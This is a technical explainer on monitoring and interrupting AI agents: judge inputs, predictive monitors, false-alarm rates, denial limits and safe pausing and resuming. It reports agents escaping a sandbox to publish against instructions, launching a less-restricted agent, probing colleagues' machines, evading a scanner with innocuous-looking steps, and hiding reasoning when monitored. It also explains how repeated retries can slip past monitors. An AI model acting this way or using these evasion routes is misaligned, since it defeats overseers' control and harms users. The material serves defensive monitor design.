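An incident described by OpenAI shows why the whole run matters. OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results to a public repository, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then publishing the work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

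To recognise this, a monitor needs the limit the user set at the start of the run, the conflicting instruction the model read later, and the model's repeated attempts to reach the outside. If a judge receives only the last few actions, the user's limit could be missing, and the publication may then look like ordinary compliance with the contest's rules.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. Kekatos and colleagues instead replayed recordings from AgentDojo through a monitor. In OpenAI's test, the model acted afresh, so it could respond to an interruption, but it might also behave well the second time by chance. The reconstructed environments were also imperfect copies.

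As mentioned earlier, OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started another coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required.
- The model explored other running machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- The model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out.

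The last example had little effect only because the command failed. A developer who uses the same test should record what an action would have done if it had worked. Otherwise, a forbidden refund that the payment system happened to decline would count as a minor miss.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or the false alarm rate, so other developers can't use the replay to estimate how often such a monitor would interrupt proper work. The replay also covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The evidence on new kinds comes from use, where OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards several weeks after it restored limited access.

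When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended this approach to customers by adding monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model that involves tools. OpenAI says the system is similar to its internal one and takes significant computing power.

### What to show the judge

The main design choice is what the judge may read. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Codex's reviewer also reads tool results and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying this monitoring is meant to "rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions".

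Anthropic withholds the agent's own text because the judge might believe it. An agent trying to delete a folder might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the folder is certainly its own. Such claims can be sincere and still be wrong. The classifier also did better in tests without the withheld material. Anthropic suspects this is because a shorter text is easier to read and gives the agent's explanations less chance to influence the verdict.

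A version that received even less text, only the tool calls, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The second model's input therefore has to include the user's messages.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs to see tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to some website, and the agent complies. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it sees an upload of passwords to an unknown address that the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the call.

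For other actions, the deciding fact appears only in a tool result, as with the owner of a job that the agent wants to cancel. Yang and colleagues found that tool results helped only when the judge also knew what the user allowed. They averaged the error rates over ten settings, using nine models:

| What the request said | Miss rate without tool results | Miss rate with tool results |
|---|---|---|
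| Original wording | 58% | 62% |
| Permitted scope added | 9% | 2% |

This makes sense, because knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help the judge if nobody has said that colleagues' jobs are off limits. A developer should first make sure the scope is stated, before considering whether showing the judge tool results is worth the risk of exposing it to hostile text.

The case for reading the agent's reasoning is strongest when a monitor has to judge where a sequence of steps is leading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's long-running model got past a scanner through steps that each looked acceptable, but it wrote openly in its reasoning that it was doing so, and a monitor reading that text wouldn't have had to infer the purpose from the steps.

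This works only while the reasoning is informative, and it has become less so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models. In one of OpenAI's tests, according to Gizmodo, just telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI concludes that it also needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

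Developers can monitor both a model's actions and its reasoning, which Anthropic regards as complementary. A monitor can block an action that breaks a rule even if the model keeps its aims out of its reasoning, and reading the reasoning may reveal a model's aims when its actions look harmless.

One way to combine them is to give the two judges different powers. For the refund agent, the first judge would read the employee's instruction, the proposed refund and the customer's record, but not the customer's mail or the agent's explanations. Only this judge could approve the refund. The second judge would read everything, including the agent's reasoning, but could only pause the run. A persuasive excuse from the agent or a false claim in the mail might stop the second judge from pausing the run, but neither could persuade the first to approve the refund.

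### Estimating the chance of a bad outcome

The judges above respond to what the agent proposes or has already done. A predictive monitor estimates how the run is likely to continue, so it can intervene before the agent takes an unacceptable step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. Leaving the kitchen is safe at first, but the robot may stay away too long.

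ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and an expert marks the unsafe ones. The software then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one model, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.

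Because recordings never cover everything, ProbGuard can add a small constant α to the count of every move that is physically possible. With `n(i,j)` for the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, `n(i)` for all recorded moves out of i, and `k(i)` for the number of states that could follow i, the probability of a possible move is:

```
P(i → j) = (n(i,j) + α) / (n(i) + α · k(i))
```

A standard program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run in a given state will never reach an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold the developer sets.

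Suppose the shop has recordings of 50 runs in which the customer's mail named a new card. In 40 of them, the agent read her record next, then paid the card on record 38 times and the new card twice. In the other 10, it paid the new card without reading the record. Ignoring the small constant, the chance of a safe outcome when the mail arrives is 38 in 50, or 76%. Once the agent has read the record, the chance rises to 38 in 40, or 95%.

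With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would interrupt all 50 runs as soon as the mail arrived, although 38 of them would have ended well. With a threshold of 70%, it would let the agent read the record first. A high threshold causes many false alarms even if the estimates are perfect, because it interrupts runs that will probably be fine.

The experiments with simulated household robots show the same effect. The robots ran on GPT-4o mini, and ProbGuard learned from 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard intervened by either halting the run or warning the agent and letting it revise its plan.

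| Response | Intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but about 87% of the runs ended with neither a completed task nor an unsafe outcome. Warning the agent at the same threshold preserved most of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. A mild response such as a warning suits a prediction, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the agent can still choose a safer plan.

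The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Some of those warnings are too late to be useful. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario.

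The estimates depend on the recordings and on the facts that the expert chose. The researchers calculate that a formal guarantee of accuracy for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 they used. ProbGuard treats all moments with the same yes-or-no answers as identical. If the shop's developer left out the fact "the mail names a new card", the monitor would give runs with such a mail the same estimate as ordinary refunds.

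### Catching the mistake that ruins the run

A monitor can also watch for the error that a run won't recover from. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) studies teams of agents, where one agent's mistake often passes unnoticed to the next. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step where a correction could have turned the failed run into a success. After each step, its monitor reads the run so far and outputs either "continue" or an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible.

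The researchers trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model for this task on about 2,300 runs in coding, mathematics and general research. They created some of the failed runs by inserting a mistake into a good run and letting the agents carry on. In the first stage of training, the model compared pairs of histories that differed by a single step. The correct response was "continue" for the history that ended just before the decisive error, and an alarm for the one that included it. The second stage rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent. When the researchers used a single stage instead, the model learned to answer "safe" every time.

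On runs held back from training, the small model named the exact step in 59.5% of the failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the good ones. The best of the larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the step in 54.0% of the failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of the good ones. On a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly placed alarms, the small model led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 66.4 to 46.6. Its lead was smaller in the research tasks, which are the most like an office agent's work, at 48.7 to 41.8. The other commercial models compared were older or smaller, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a current flagship model might come closer.

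The small model also did best on Who&When, a separate benchmark of failed runs. It identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. This suggests that the small model hadn't merely learned patterns specific to its training data.

AgentForesight detects an error only once it is in the history. Each step in the history includes its result, so an alarm about a refund to the wrong card would come after the payment. Such a monitor would be useful for the refund agent's earlier mistakes. If the agent opened the record of another customer with the same name at step 2, an alarm then would leave two steps to correct the mistake before any money moved. AgentForesight also looks for failed tasks, so it would count a run that achieves its goal by harmful means as a success.

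## Weighing false alarms and choosing a response

Depending on how the harness responds, a false alarm may only make an agent retry once, or it may end a four-hour run and waste all that work. To choose a response, the developer therefore needs to know how many flags to expect in a run, how many of them will be real, and how much each response would disrupt the run when the monitor is wrong, as well as the monitor's error rates.

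### Small error rates over a long run

In the tests described earlier, the two stages of Claude Code's classifier together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose every flag ended the run. A harmless run would then finish only if the classifier judged every action correctly. With `f` for the false alarm rate and `n` for the number of checked actions, and assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly ending the run is:

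```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

| Harmless actions checked | Runs wrongly ended at 0.4% | Runs wrongly ended at 8.5% (first stage alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the refund and the mail) | 0.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 100 | 33% | Nearly all |
| 250 | 63% | Nearly all |

The shop could tolerate the 0.8% false alarm rate, since at 30 refunds a day it would lose a good run only about every four days. A coding agent that works through the night could not be run this way.

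Real errors aren't independent. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, so a run that keeps using an unfamiliar server may collect several false alarms while most runs have none. With 100 checked actions per run, the average is 0.4 false alarms per run however they cluster. The share of runs that end wrongly could range from 0.4%, if the classifier got each run either entirely right or entirely wrong, to 40%, if no run had more than one false alarm. The 33% from the formula is therefore close to the worst case.

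Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much clustering helps. One agent held a secret, and another pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, flagged the calls in which the first agent was about to give in. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless control runs. The runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, so if errors were independent, about 69% of these runs would contain at least one flag. The actual share was 59%, which is lower but still far too high for a system that halts on every flag.

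Anthropic reports that in ordinary use at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions included a denial by the classifier. Those sessions would have ended early if a denial ended the session. The 10% isn't a false alarm rate, because some of the denials were surely correct.

Anyone who wants to halt a run on a flag should measure false alarms per run instead of per action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that a monitor flags at least once. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a statistical test that a monitor can repeat after every step while keeping the false alarm rate for the whole run under a chosen limit. The test does not assume that the scores at different steps are independent.

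Limiting the share of harmless runs that are halted greatly reduces detection. At the original threshold, Raghav's probe caught 82% of the leaking calls. At a threshold strict enough to halt only about 5% of harmless runs, it caught 26% of the leaking runs in time. The false alarm rate also depends on which runs are used to choose the threshold. When Raghav chose it on the probe's own training runs, the probe halted 29% of the harmless test runs instead of 5%.

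### Why most flags can be false

The share of flags that are real depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is harmful, which is an assumption, since Anthropic's test sets don't reveal the real rate. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, 100,000 checked actions would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
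| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only 83 of the 483 flags are real, or about one in six. As a formula, with `h` for the share of actions that are harmful and `m` for the miss rate:

```
share of flags that are real = h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)
```

If one action in 100 were harmful, about two in three flags would be correct. If one in 10,000 were harmful, only one flag in 49 would be. At one in 1,000, the classifier's first stage alone, which has an 8.5% false alarm rate, would raise about 90 false alarms for every harmful action it caught.

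People who overlook this effect expect a detector with good error rates to raise mostly real alarms, a mistake that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls the base-rate fallacy. Published test results encourage the mistake because their test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how a simple detector of their own would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of an organisation's sessions. The detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but at its working threshold it would have raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

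The kind of harmless session mattered almost as much as the number of attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of harmless sessions that looked ordinary and 38.7% of those that the benchmark's designers had made to look suspicious. For the shop, the suspicious-looking sessions would come from customers who really have replaced their cards.

Raising the alarm threshold doesn't necessarily help with false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from existing agent monitors on two benchmarks. Depending on the monitor and benchmark, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. These false alarms had much the same scores as the real ones, so no cutoff separated the two groups. Yan and colleagues trained a second model to sort the alarms so that reviewers with little time can look first at the ones that are probably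 false.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a monitor's threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle. That is sensible for alerts that go to a person, but it only sets the workload. The shop would still have to find out how many bad refunds the monitor misses at that threshold.

### How much 52 cases can show

The range given earlier for the classifier's miss rate, 9% to 30%, is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved the measured 17%. It comes from the Wilson formula, a common choice for small samples. With `p` for the observed rate, `n` for the number of cases and `z` = 1.96:

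```
(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With ten times the original 52 cases and the same miss rate, the range would narrow to 14% to 21%. The false alarm rate is much better established because it rests on 10,000 calls. The same formula gives a range of 0.3% to 0.5%, or somewhat wider if the errors cluster.

In the example of 100,000 actions, the uncertainty about misses hardly changes the share of flagged actions that are harmful, which would be 15% at one end of the interval and 18% at the other. But the number of harmful actions that get through could be anywhere from 9 to 30.

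Small test sets are common in this field. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compares monitors on 72 runs, 38 of them with a violation. One language model judge caught 52.6% of the violations, with an interval of 37% to 68%, so it's unclear whether that judge catches more or less than half of violations. A perfect score on a few cases also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the shop collects ten bad refunds and its monitor catches all ten, the true miss rate could still plausibly be about 25%.

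### Three kinds of test data

No single test set can supply all the numbers in these calculations.

| Test data | What it can measure | Main weakness | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | False alarms, and flags per day | Very few harmful actions | Last month's refunds |
| Captured real failures | Misses on mistakes the agent really makes | Few cases, and only those somebody noticed | Refunds that a clerk later had to correct |
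| Synthetic cases | Misses on rare dangers, and differences between two versions of a monitor | The rates may not carry over to real use | Recorded runs with a changed card number |

Ordinary traffic is plentiful but unlabelled. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful actions, and someone would have to find them. A developer who treats the whole sample as harmless will count correct flags as false alarms. With the error rates above, about eight of the 48 flags would be miscounted this way. People's decisions are also unreliable labels, because people approve nearly everything. OpenAI used such labels when it compared Auto-review with requests that users had approved.

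Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous situations. Such cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but a monitor can learn to recognise signs of how they were made. Abbasi and colleagues trained a text classifier on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 runs written by a language model. The classifier separated attacks from harmless runs almost perfectly on held-out runs from the same benchmark, but did no better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo. One of its clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training runs and 5% of the attacked ones.

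A language model given written instructions to act as a monitor, and trained on neither benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo. It ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 93% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten alerts from the version using an open-weight model would have been real.

The shop can avoid the worst of this by building its synthetic cases in pairs. For each pair, it would take a real refund run and change only the card number, or only the clerk's earlier refund, so both versions have the same style, length and date. A monitor could then tell them apart only by the changed fact. The shop should also include harmless cases that look suspicious.

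### Responses in order of cost

A harness can respond to a flag in at least five ways. The table lists them by what a false alarm usually costs.

| Response | What happens to a flagged refund | Cost if the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness pays and records the flag | Someone's time, if anyone reads the log |
| Warn | The harness tells the agent what looks wrong, and pays if the agent repeats the request | One more model call |
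| Block and continue | The harness refuses the refund and gives the reason, and the run goes on | A retry, or a question to the employee |
| Pause | The harness holds the refund until a clerk decides | The clerk's time and the customer's wait |
| Halt | The harness ends the run | The unfinished work, which somebody must restart or do by hand |

The order can change, since a pause at two in the morning may be as disruptive as a halt if no clerk looks at it until nine. Logging prevents nothing, but it is a good way to start with a new rule because the shop can count false alarms on ordinary traffic before the rule interrupts anyone.

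One monitor can use several responses, as with the severity levels in *AgentLTL*. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor with two kinds of rules. If a call breaks an explicit rule, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would exceed a soft limit on the run's activity, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half so that it doesn't interrupt the agent again at the same level. The shop might set a soft limit of 20 refunds a day, which would rise to 30 and then to 45. This is a reasonable way to notice a busy day, but a limit that rises each time it is reached can't cap the shop's losses, so the shop would also need a fixed maximum.

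### An expected-cost rule

If the only choices are to allow or refuse an action, the decision depends on two costs. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, give the standard rule for language models that review code: reject a change when

```
probability that it is bad ≥ cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false rejection + cost of a false approval)
```

If approving a bad change is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold for rejecting a change is a 50% probability that it is bad. If approving a bad change is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%.

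With five responses, the developer can compare their expected costs directly. Let `p` be the probability that the action is wrong, `H` the loss if it goes ahead wrongly, `r` the share of wrong actions that still get through under a given response, and `k` the cost of the response itself. The harness then picks the response with the lowest value of:

```
p · r · H + k
```

Suppose a monitor flags a refund, and one in six of its flags is correct. The values of `r` and `k` below are invented, and `H` is the amount of the refund.

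| Response | r | k | Expected cost, $80 refund | Expected cost, $800 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | $0 | $13.33 | $133.33 |
| Warn | 0.6 | $0.20 | $8.20 | $80.20 |
| Block and continue | 0.3 | $2 | **$6.00** | $42.00 |
| Pause | 0.05 | $6 | $6.67 | **$12.67** |
| Halt | 0.05 | $20 | $20.67 | $26.67 |

A flag with the same chance of being real leads to a block for the smaller refund and a pause for the larger one, with the switch at $96. For a refund that the monitor did not flag, `p` is about 1 in 5,900 under the earlier assumptions, so the expected loss on $800 is 14 cents and even a warning would cost more than it saves.

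Halting is never the best choice in this table, because a clerk decides on the refund after either a pause or a halt, and the halt also loses the rest of the run. However, the calculation covers only one action. If the flag suggests that someone has hijacked the agent, everything it does next is suspect, and the possible loss from those later actions belongs in `H` too. A halt also makes more sense when no clerk is available to answer a pause.

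*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind in a simulation. Its system multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated consequence, adds a penalty for each response and chooses the response with the lowest total. The choice also depends on whether the action is reversible. For example, the system can run a reversible change in a sandbox first and send an irreversible one to a person for approval. Harmful actions got through in 7.0% of simulated runs, compared with 14.8% when the system assigned the same responses by probability alone, using the same amount of computing.

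Most of that gain came from matching the response to how reversible the action was. When the researchers allowed CASEL only one response, a further automatic check, the figure rose to 15.5%. A simpler rule that multiplied probability by consequence and gave the riskiest actions the strongest available response did slightly better than CASEL on harm (5.8%), but it sent 45% more actions to people. Setting a risk budget for the whole run made results worse, because once a run had exhausted its budget, the system used its checks on late, low-risk actions. These figures all depend on how well each response works, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

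In practice, `p` is the least reliable number in the formula, and a language model asked to estimate it may give a different answer when the prompt states the costs. Kudum and colleagues had four models review 720 code changes, half of which failed their tests. Some prompts put the same cost on both kinds of error, and others made a false approval ten times as costly. The estimated probability of failure moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, though it should have stayed the same because the evidence was identical. For three of the four models, this was clearly more than the change from repeating the same prompt. A Mistral model reported exactly the 9.1% threshold in 37 of 80 cases where the prompt stated it and the other evidence raised no warning. It never did so in 80 matching cases where the prompt left that number out.

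Under the higher cost, the models' decisions were worse than rejecting every change. When code applied the same threshold to the estimates from the equal-cost prompts, the losses fell for all four models. The shop should therefore ask its judge only how likely the refund is to be wrong, and keep the amounts and costs in the code that chooses the response. Poor estimates can still lead to poor decisions. Even with the better estimates, code using the 9.1% threshold accepted at most 2.25% of the changes, although half of all the changes were good.

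### Blocking and letting the agent continue

Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on the third response. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent sees which rule its denied action broke, along with an instruction from Anthropic to respect the boundary and find a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to only one retry, so Anthropic can accept a 0.4% false alarm rate in sessions with hundreds of actions.

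After a denial, the agent often finds another way to do the task. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the user decided what to do next. In another, it stopped Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting machines that were running other training jobs.

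This works best when a safer route to the goal exists. A coding agent can usually save a file somewhere else, but the refund agent's only proper way to pay is its one refund tool. After a denial, it can correct the card or the amount, or ask the employee.

### Limits on repeated denials

Both products limit how often an agent can run into a block.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
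| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit, with a user present | The harness asks the user to approve actions | The harness aborts the turn |
| At the limit, with no way to ask a user | The harness refuses the action, and the agent keeps working | The harness aborts the turn |

In Claude Code, approving the action that the harness asks about switches the automatic checks back on. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on denials, but according to its current documentation, the run now continues. Continuing saves the rest of the work if the denials were false alarms, but it removes the one response that would have stopped a persistent agent.

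Chance alone almost never produces three false denials in a row. If the errors were independent, a 0.4% false-denial rate would make the odds about 1 in 16 million for any three harmless actions. When three denials do occur in a row, either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier keeps making the same mistake because it lacks some fact. The harness can't distinguish these cases, but a person usually can.

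The overall limits catch denials that are spread out between approved actions. Claude Code counts denials over the whole session, so false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions. OpenAI counts only the last 50 reviews, which avoids that problem but lets an agent continue indefinitely if it never has more than nine denials in any 50 reviews.

The drawback of block-and-continue is that every further attempt gives the agent another chance to find an action that the monitor wrongly allows. If the classifier missed each harmful attempt with a probability of 17%, independently of the others, at least one attempt would succeed in 43% of cases with three attempts, and in 98% with 20. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual odds could be lower or higher. A classifier that has blocked an action will probably block a similar one, but an agent that has read the reason for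 the denial can choose its next attempt better. The concern is practical, since OpenAI's long-running model got past a scanner after a block.

The limits are meant to address this objection. Anthropic calls its limits a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards something the user wouldn't want, and OpenAI stops the run after repeated denials to make it less likely that Codex games the reviewer. In the calculation above, stopping after three denials in a row reduces the agent's chance of success from 98% to 43%. That is still two and a half times what it would be if the run stopped after the first denial, so three attempts are too many for an action that nobody can undo.

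The shop can set its limits according to what is at stake. After one denied refund, the harness could hold every further refund for that order until a clerk reviews it, while the agent keeps reading records and mail. After three denials of any kind, the harness would pause the whole run. At night, when no clerk is available, the harness would have to count the denials itself and halt the run at the third.

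## Pausing a run and resuming it safely

A pause may last a few seconds or several days. In that time the server may restart, a colleague may change the order, or a developer may update the agent. Pausing the refund agent before step 4 and resuming it later therefore takes more than stopping a program:

1. Let any tool call that has started finish, and stop before the refund begins, so that nothing is half done.
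2. Save the history, the proposed refund and the values that the monitor's rules keep.
3. Shut down the process that was running the agent, so that it doesn't occupy a server overnight.
4. Send the clerk a question that identifies the waiting refund.
5. Receive the answer, and check that it belongs to that question and comes from someone who may give it.
6. Check that the facts behind the refund still hold.
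7. Make the payment and give the model the result.

Existing frameworks do much of the work in the first five steps. They leave most of the sixth to the developer.

### Saving the run

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, divides an agent's work into units of code called nodes. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a developer pauses a run by calling the function `interrupt()` inside a node. LangGraph then saves the run's state as a checkpoint under a thread ID and waits for a person's answer. To resume, the application supplies that answer and the same thread ID. A different ID would start a new run with no history. The checkpoint should be in a database, because one held in memory disappears when the server restarts.

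LangGraph implements the pause as an exception, the mechanism programs normally use to report errors. If the developer has wrapped the node's code in a handler that catches every error, the handler catches the pause too, and the program continues with the code after the handler. In the worst case, the refund goes out without anyone's approval, so the shop should test that the pause stops the refund.

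OpenAI's software turns a paused run into text that the application can store and later load in another process. TanStack can work without a database. According to its *Overview* of interrupts, the browser sends the whole history back with the answer, and the server rebuilds the paused step from it. That is convenient for a chat application, but the shop would be relying on the browser's copy of the history when it pays. Genkit accepts an answer only if it matches a paused tool call in the session's history, which protects the tools from forged approvals.

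A saved run also depends on the software that will resume it. Suppose a developer changes the refund tool while the run is paused so that it takes amounts in cents. The saved request for 80 would then refund 80 cents. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with the state so that the application can load the matching code. *Resume stopped agents*, from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), warns that ADK doesn't support changing a stopped workflow before it resumes, such as by adding or removing agents.

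### The question and the answer

The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) is a format for messages between agents and the applications people use to work with them. Under the rules in AG-UI's *Interrupts*, a run that needs an answer doesn't stay open. It sends out the state it will need later and ends with one or more questions, and the answers start a new run on the same thread. A shortened question about the refund, and an answer to it, might look like this:

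```
question:  id: "q-1182"
           reason: "tool_call"
           toolCallId: "refund-1182"
           message: "Refund $80 to the card on record for order 1182?"
           expiresAt: "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"

answer:    interruptId: "q-1182"
           status: "resolved"
           payload: { approved: true }
```

The clerk has four options:

| Decision | What the application sends | Effect on the refund |
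|---|---|---|
| Approve | `approved: true` | The harness pays $80 |
| Reject | `approved: false` | The harness pays nothing |
| Modify | `approved: true` and `editedArgs` with the new details | The harness pays what the clerk entered |
| Close the question without deciding | The status "cancelled" | The harness pays nothing |

The edited details replace all of the original ones, so if the clerk's screen sends only a new amount, the request no longer specifies a card. The harness also has to repeat its checks on the edited request, because the clerk may have mistyped the amount. Genkit, however, doesn't allow changes to the input of a tool call it reruns, so a clerk who wanted a different amount would have to reject the refund and let the agent propose another.

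AG-UI also requires that an application can safely send the same answer twice. If the clerk double-clicks "approve", the shop should make one payment.

### Code that runs again

When LangGraph resumes a run, it doesn't continue from the line where the run paused. It restarts the node from the beginning, and when the code reaches `interrupt()` again, the function returns the clerk's answer. Everything before that line runs a second time. Suppose a developer puts the refund and the confirmation mail in one node and wants a clerk to approve the mail:

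```
issue_refund(order=1182, amount=80)
approved = interrupt("Send this mail to the customer?")
if approved:
    send_mail(order=1182)
```

On the first pass, the node pays $80 and pauses. When the clerk approves the mail, the node starts over and pays another $80 before sending it. If the code repeats the question until it gets a valid answer, and the clerk gives two invalid answers first, the node runs four times and the shop pays $320, unless the payment system rejects the duplicate payments.

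LangChain tells developers to put side effects after the pause or in a separate node. One developer on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, objected that splitting nodes felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime" and asked how a node could detect that it was resuming. An internal flag seemed to show this, but LangGraph also sets the flag when retrying a node, so the developer thought it was a bad choice for a product.

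Several other frameworks also repeat code when a run resumes. Strands Agents executes the paused tool or hook again, but CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input*, a guide to connecting a Strands agent to a web page, describes the tool as continuing where it left off. A developer who reads only that guide could put a payment before the pause, where it could be made twice. A developer can test for this by adding a counter just before the pause, which will read 2 after resumption if the code has run again.

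Genkit offers two ways to resume. `restart()` runs the paused tool again, while `respond()` gives the model the clerk's answer as the tool's result without running the tool. If the refund tool paused before paying and the developer chose `respond()`, the model would receive the clerk's approval even though no money had moved, and it might tell the customer that the payment was on its way.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes Code Mode, in which the model writes a program that calls tools, and explains how to restart that program without repeating finished calls. After a person approves a call, the program starts over, but the software takes the results of finished calls from a log and runs only the approved call and those that follow.

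| Framework | What runs again on resumption | Risk for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The whole node | A refund made before the pause goes out twice |
| Strands Agents | The tool or hook that paused | A refund made before the pause goes out twice |
| Genkit with `restart()` | The tool that paused | A refund made before the pause goes out twice |
| Genkit with `respond()` | Nothing | The tool never makes a refund planned for after the pause |
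| OpenAI's agent software | No tool code, because the pause comes before the tool starts | None from the pause itself |
| Cloudflare's Code Mode | The program, with finished calls taken from a log | None if the log is complete |
| ADK | Any tool call without a recorded result | A refund goes out twice if its result was lost |

A log doesn't remove the risk entirely. If the server crashes after the payment system moves the money but before the harness records the result, the log contains an unfinished refund, and a harness that repeats unfinished calls will pay again. ADK therefore guarantees only that a tool runs at least once, and warns that tools that make purchases need their own protection against duplicates. Recording the refund as finished before paying wouldn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps could leave the customer without her money.

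### Idempotency keys

The payment system can solve this problem if each request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the harness repeats the request. The first time the system receives the key, it makes the payment and saves the result. If the key arrives again, as it would on the second pass through the faulty node, the system returns the saved result without paying again.

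*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) considers a payment whose confirmation gets lost. The agent should try again only if the money didn't move, but it receives the same error either way, so even a better model couldn't tell from the error what to do. The tool can help by letting the agent look up what happened, or by making a repeat harmless, as an idempotency key does. Wang tested models from three families on the same tasks with different versions of the tools. Safeguards such as idempotency and conditional changes reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0.

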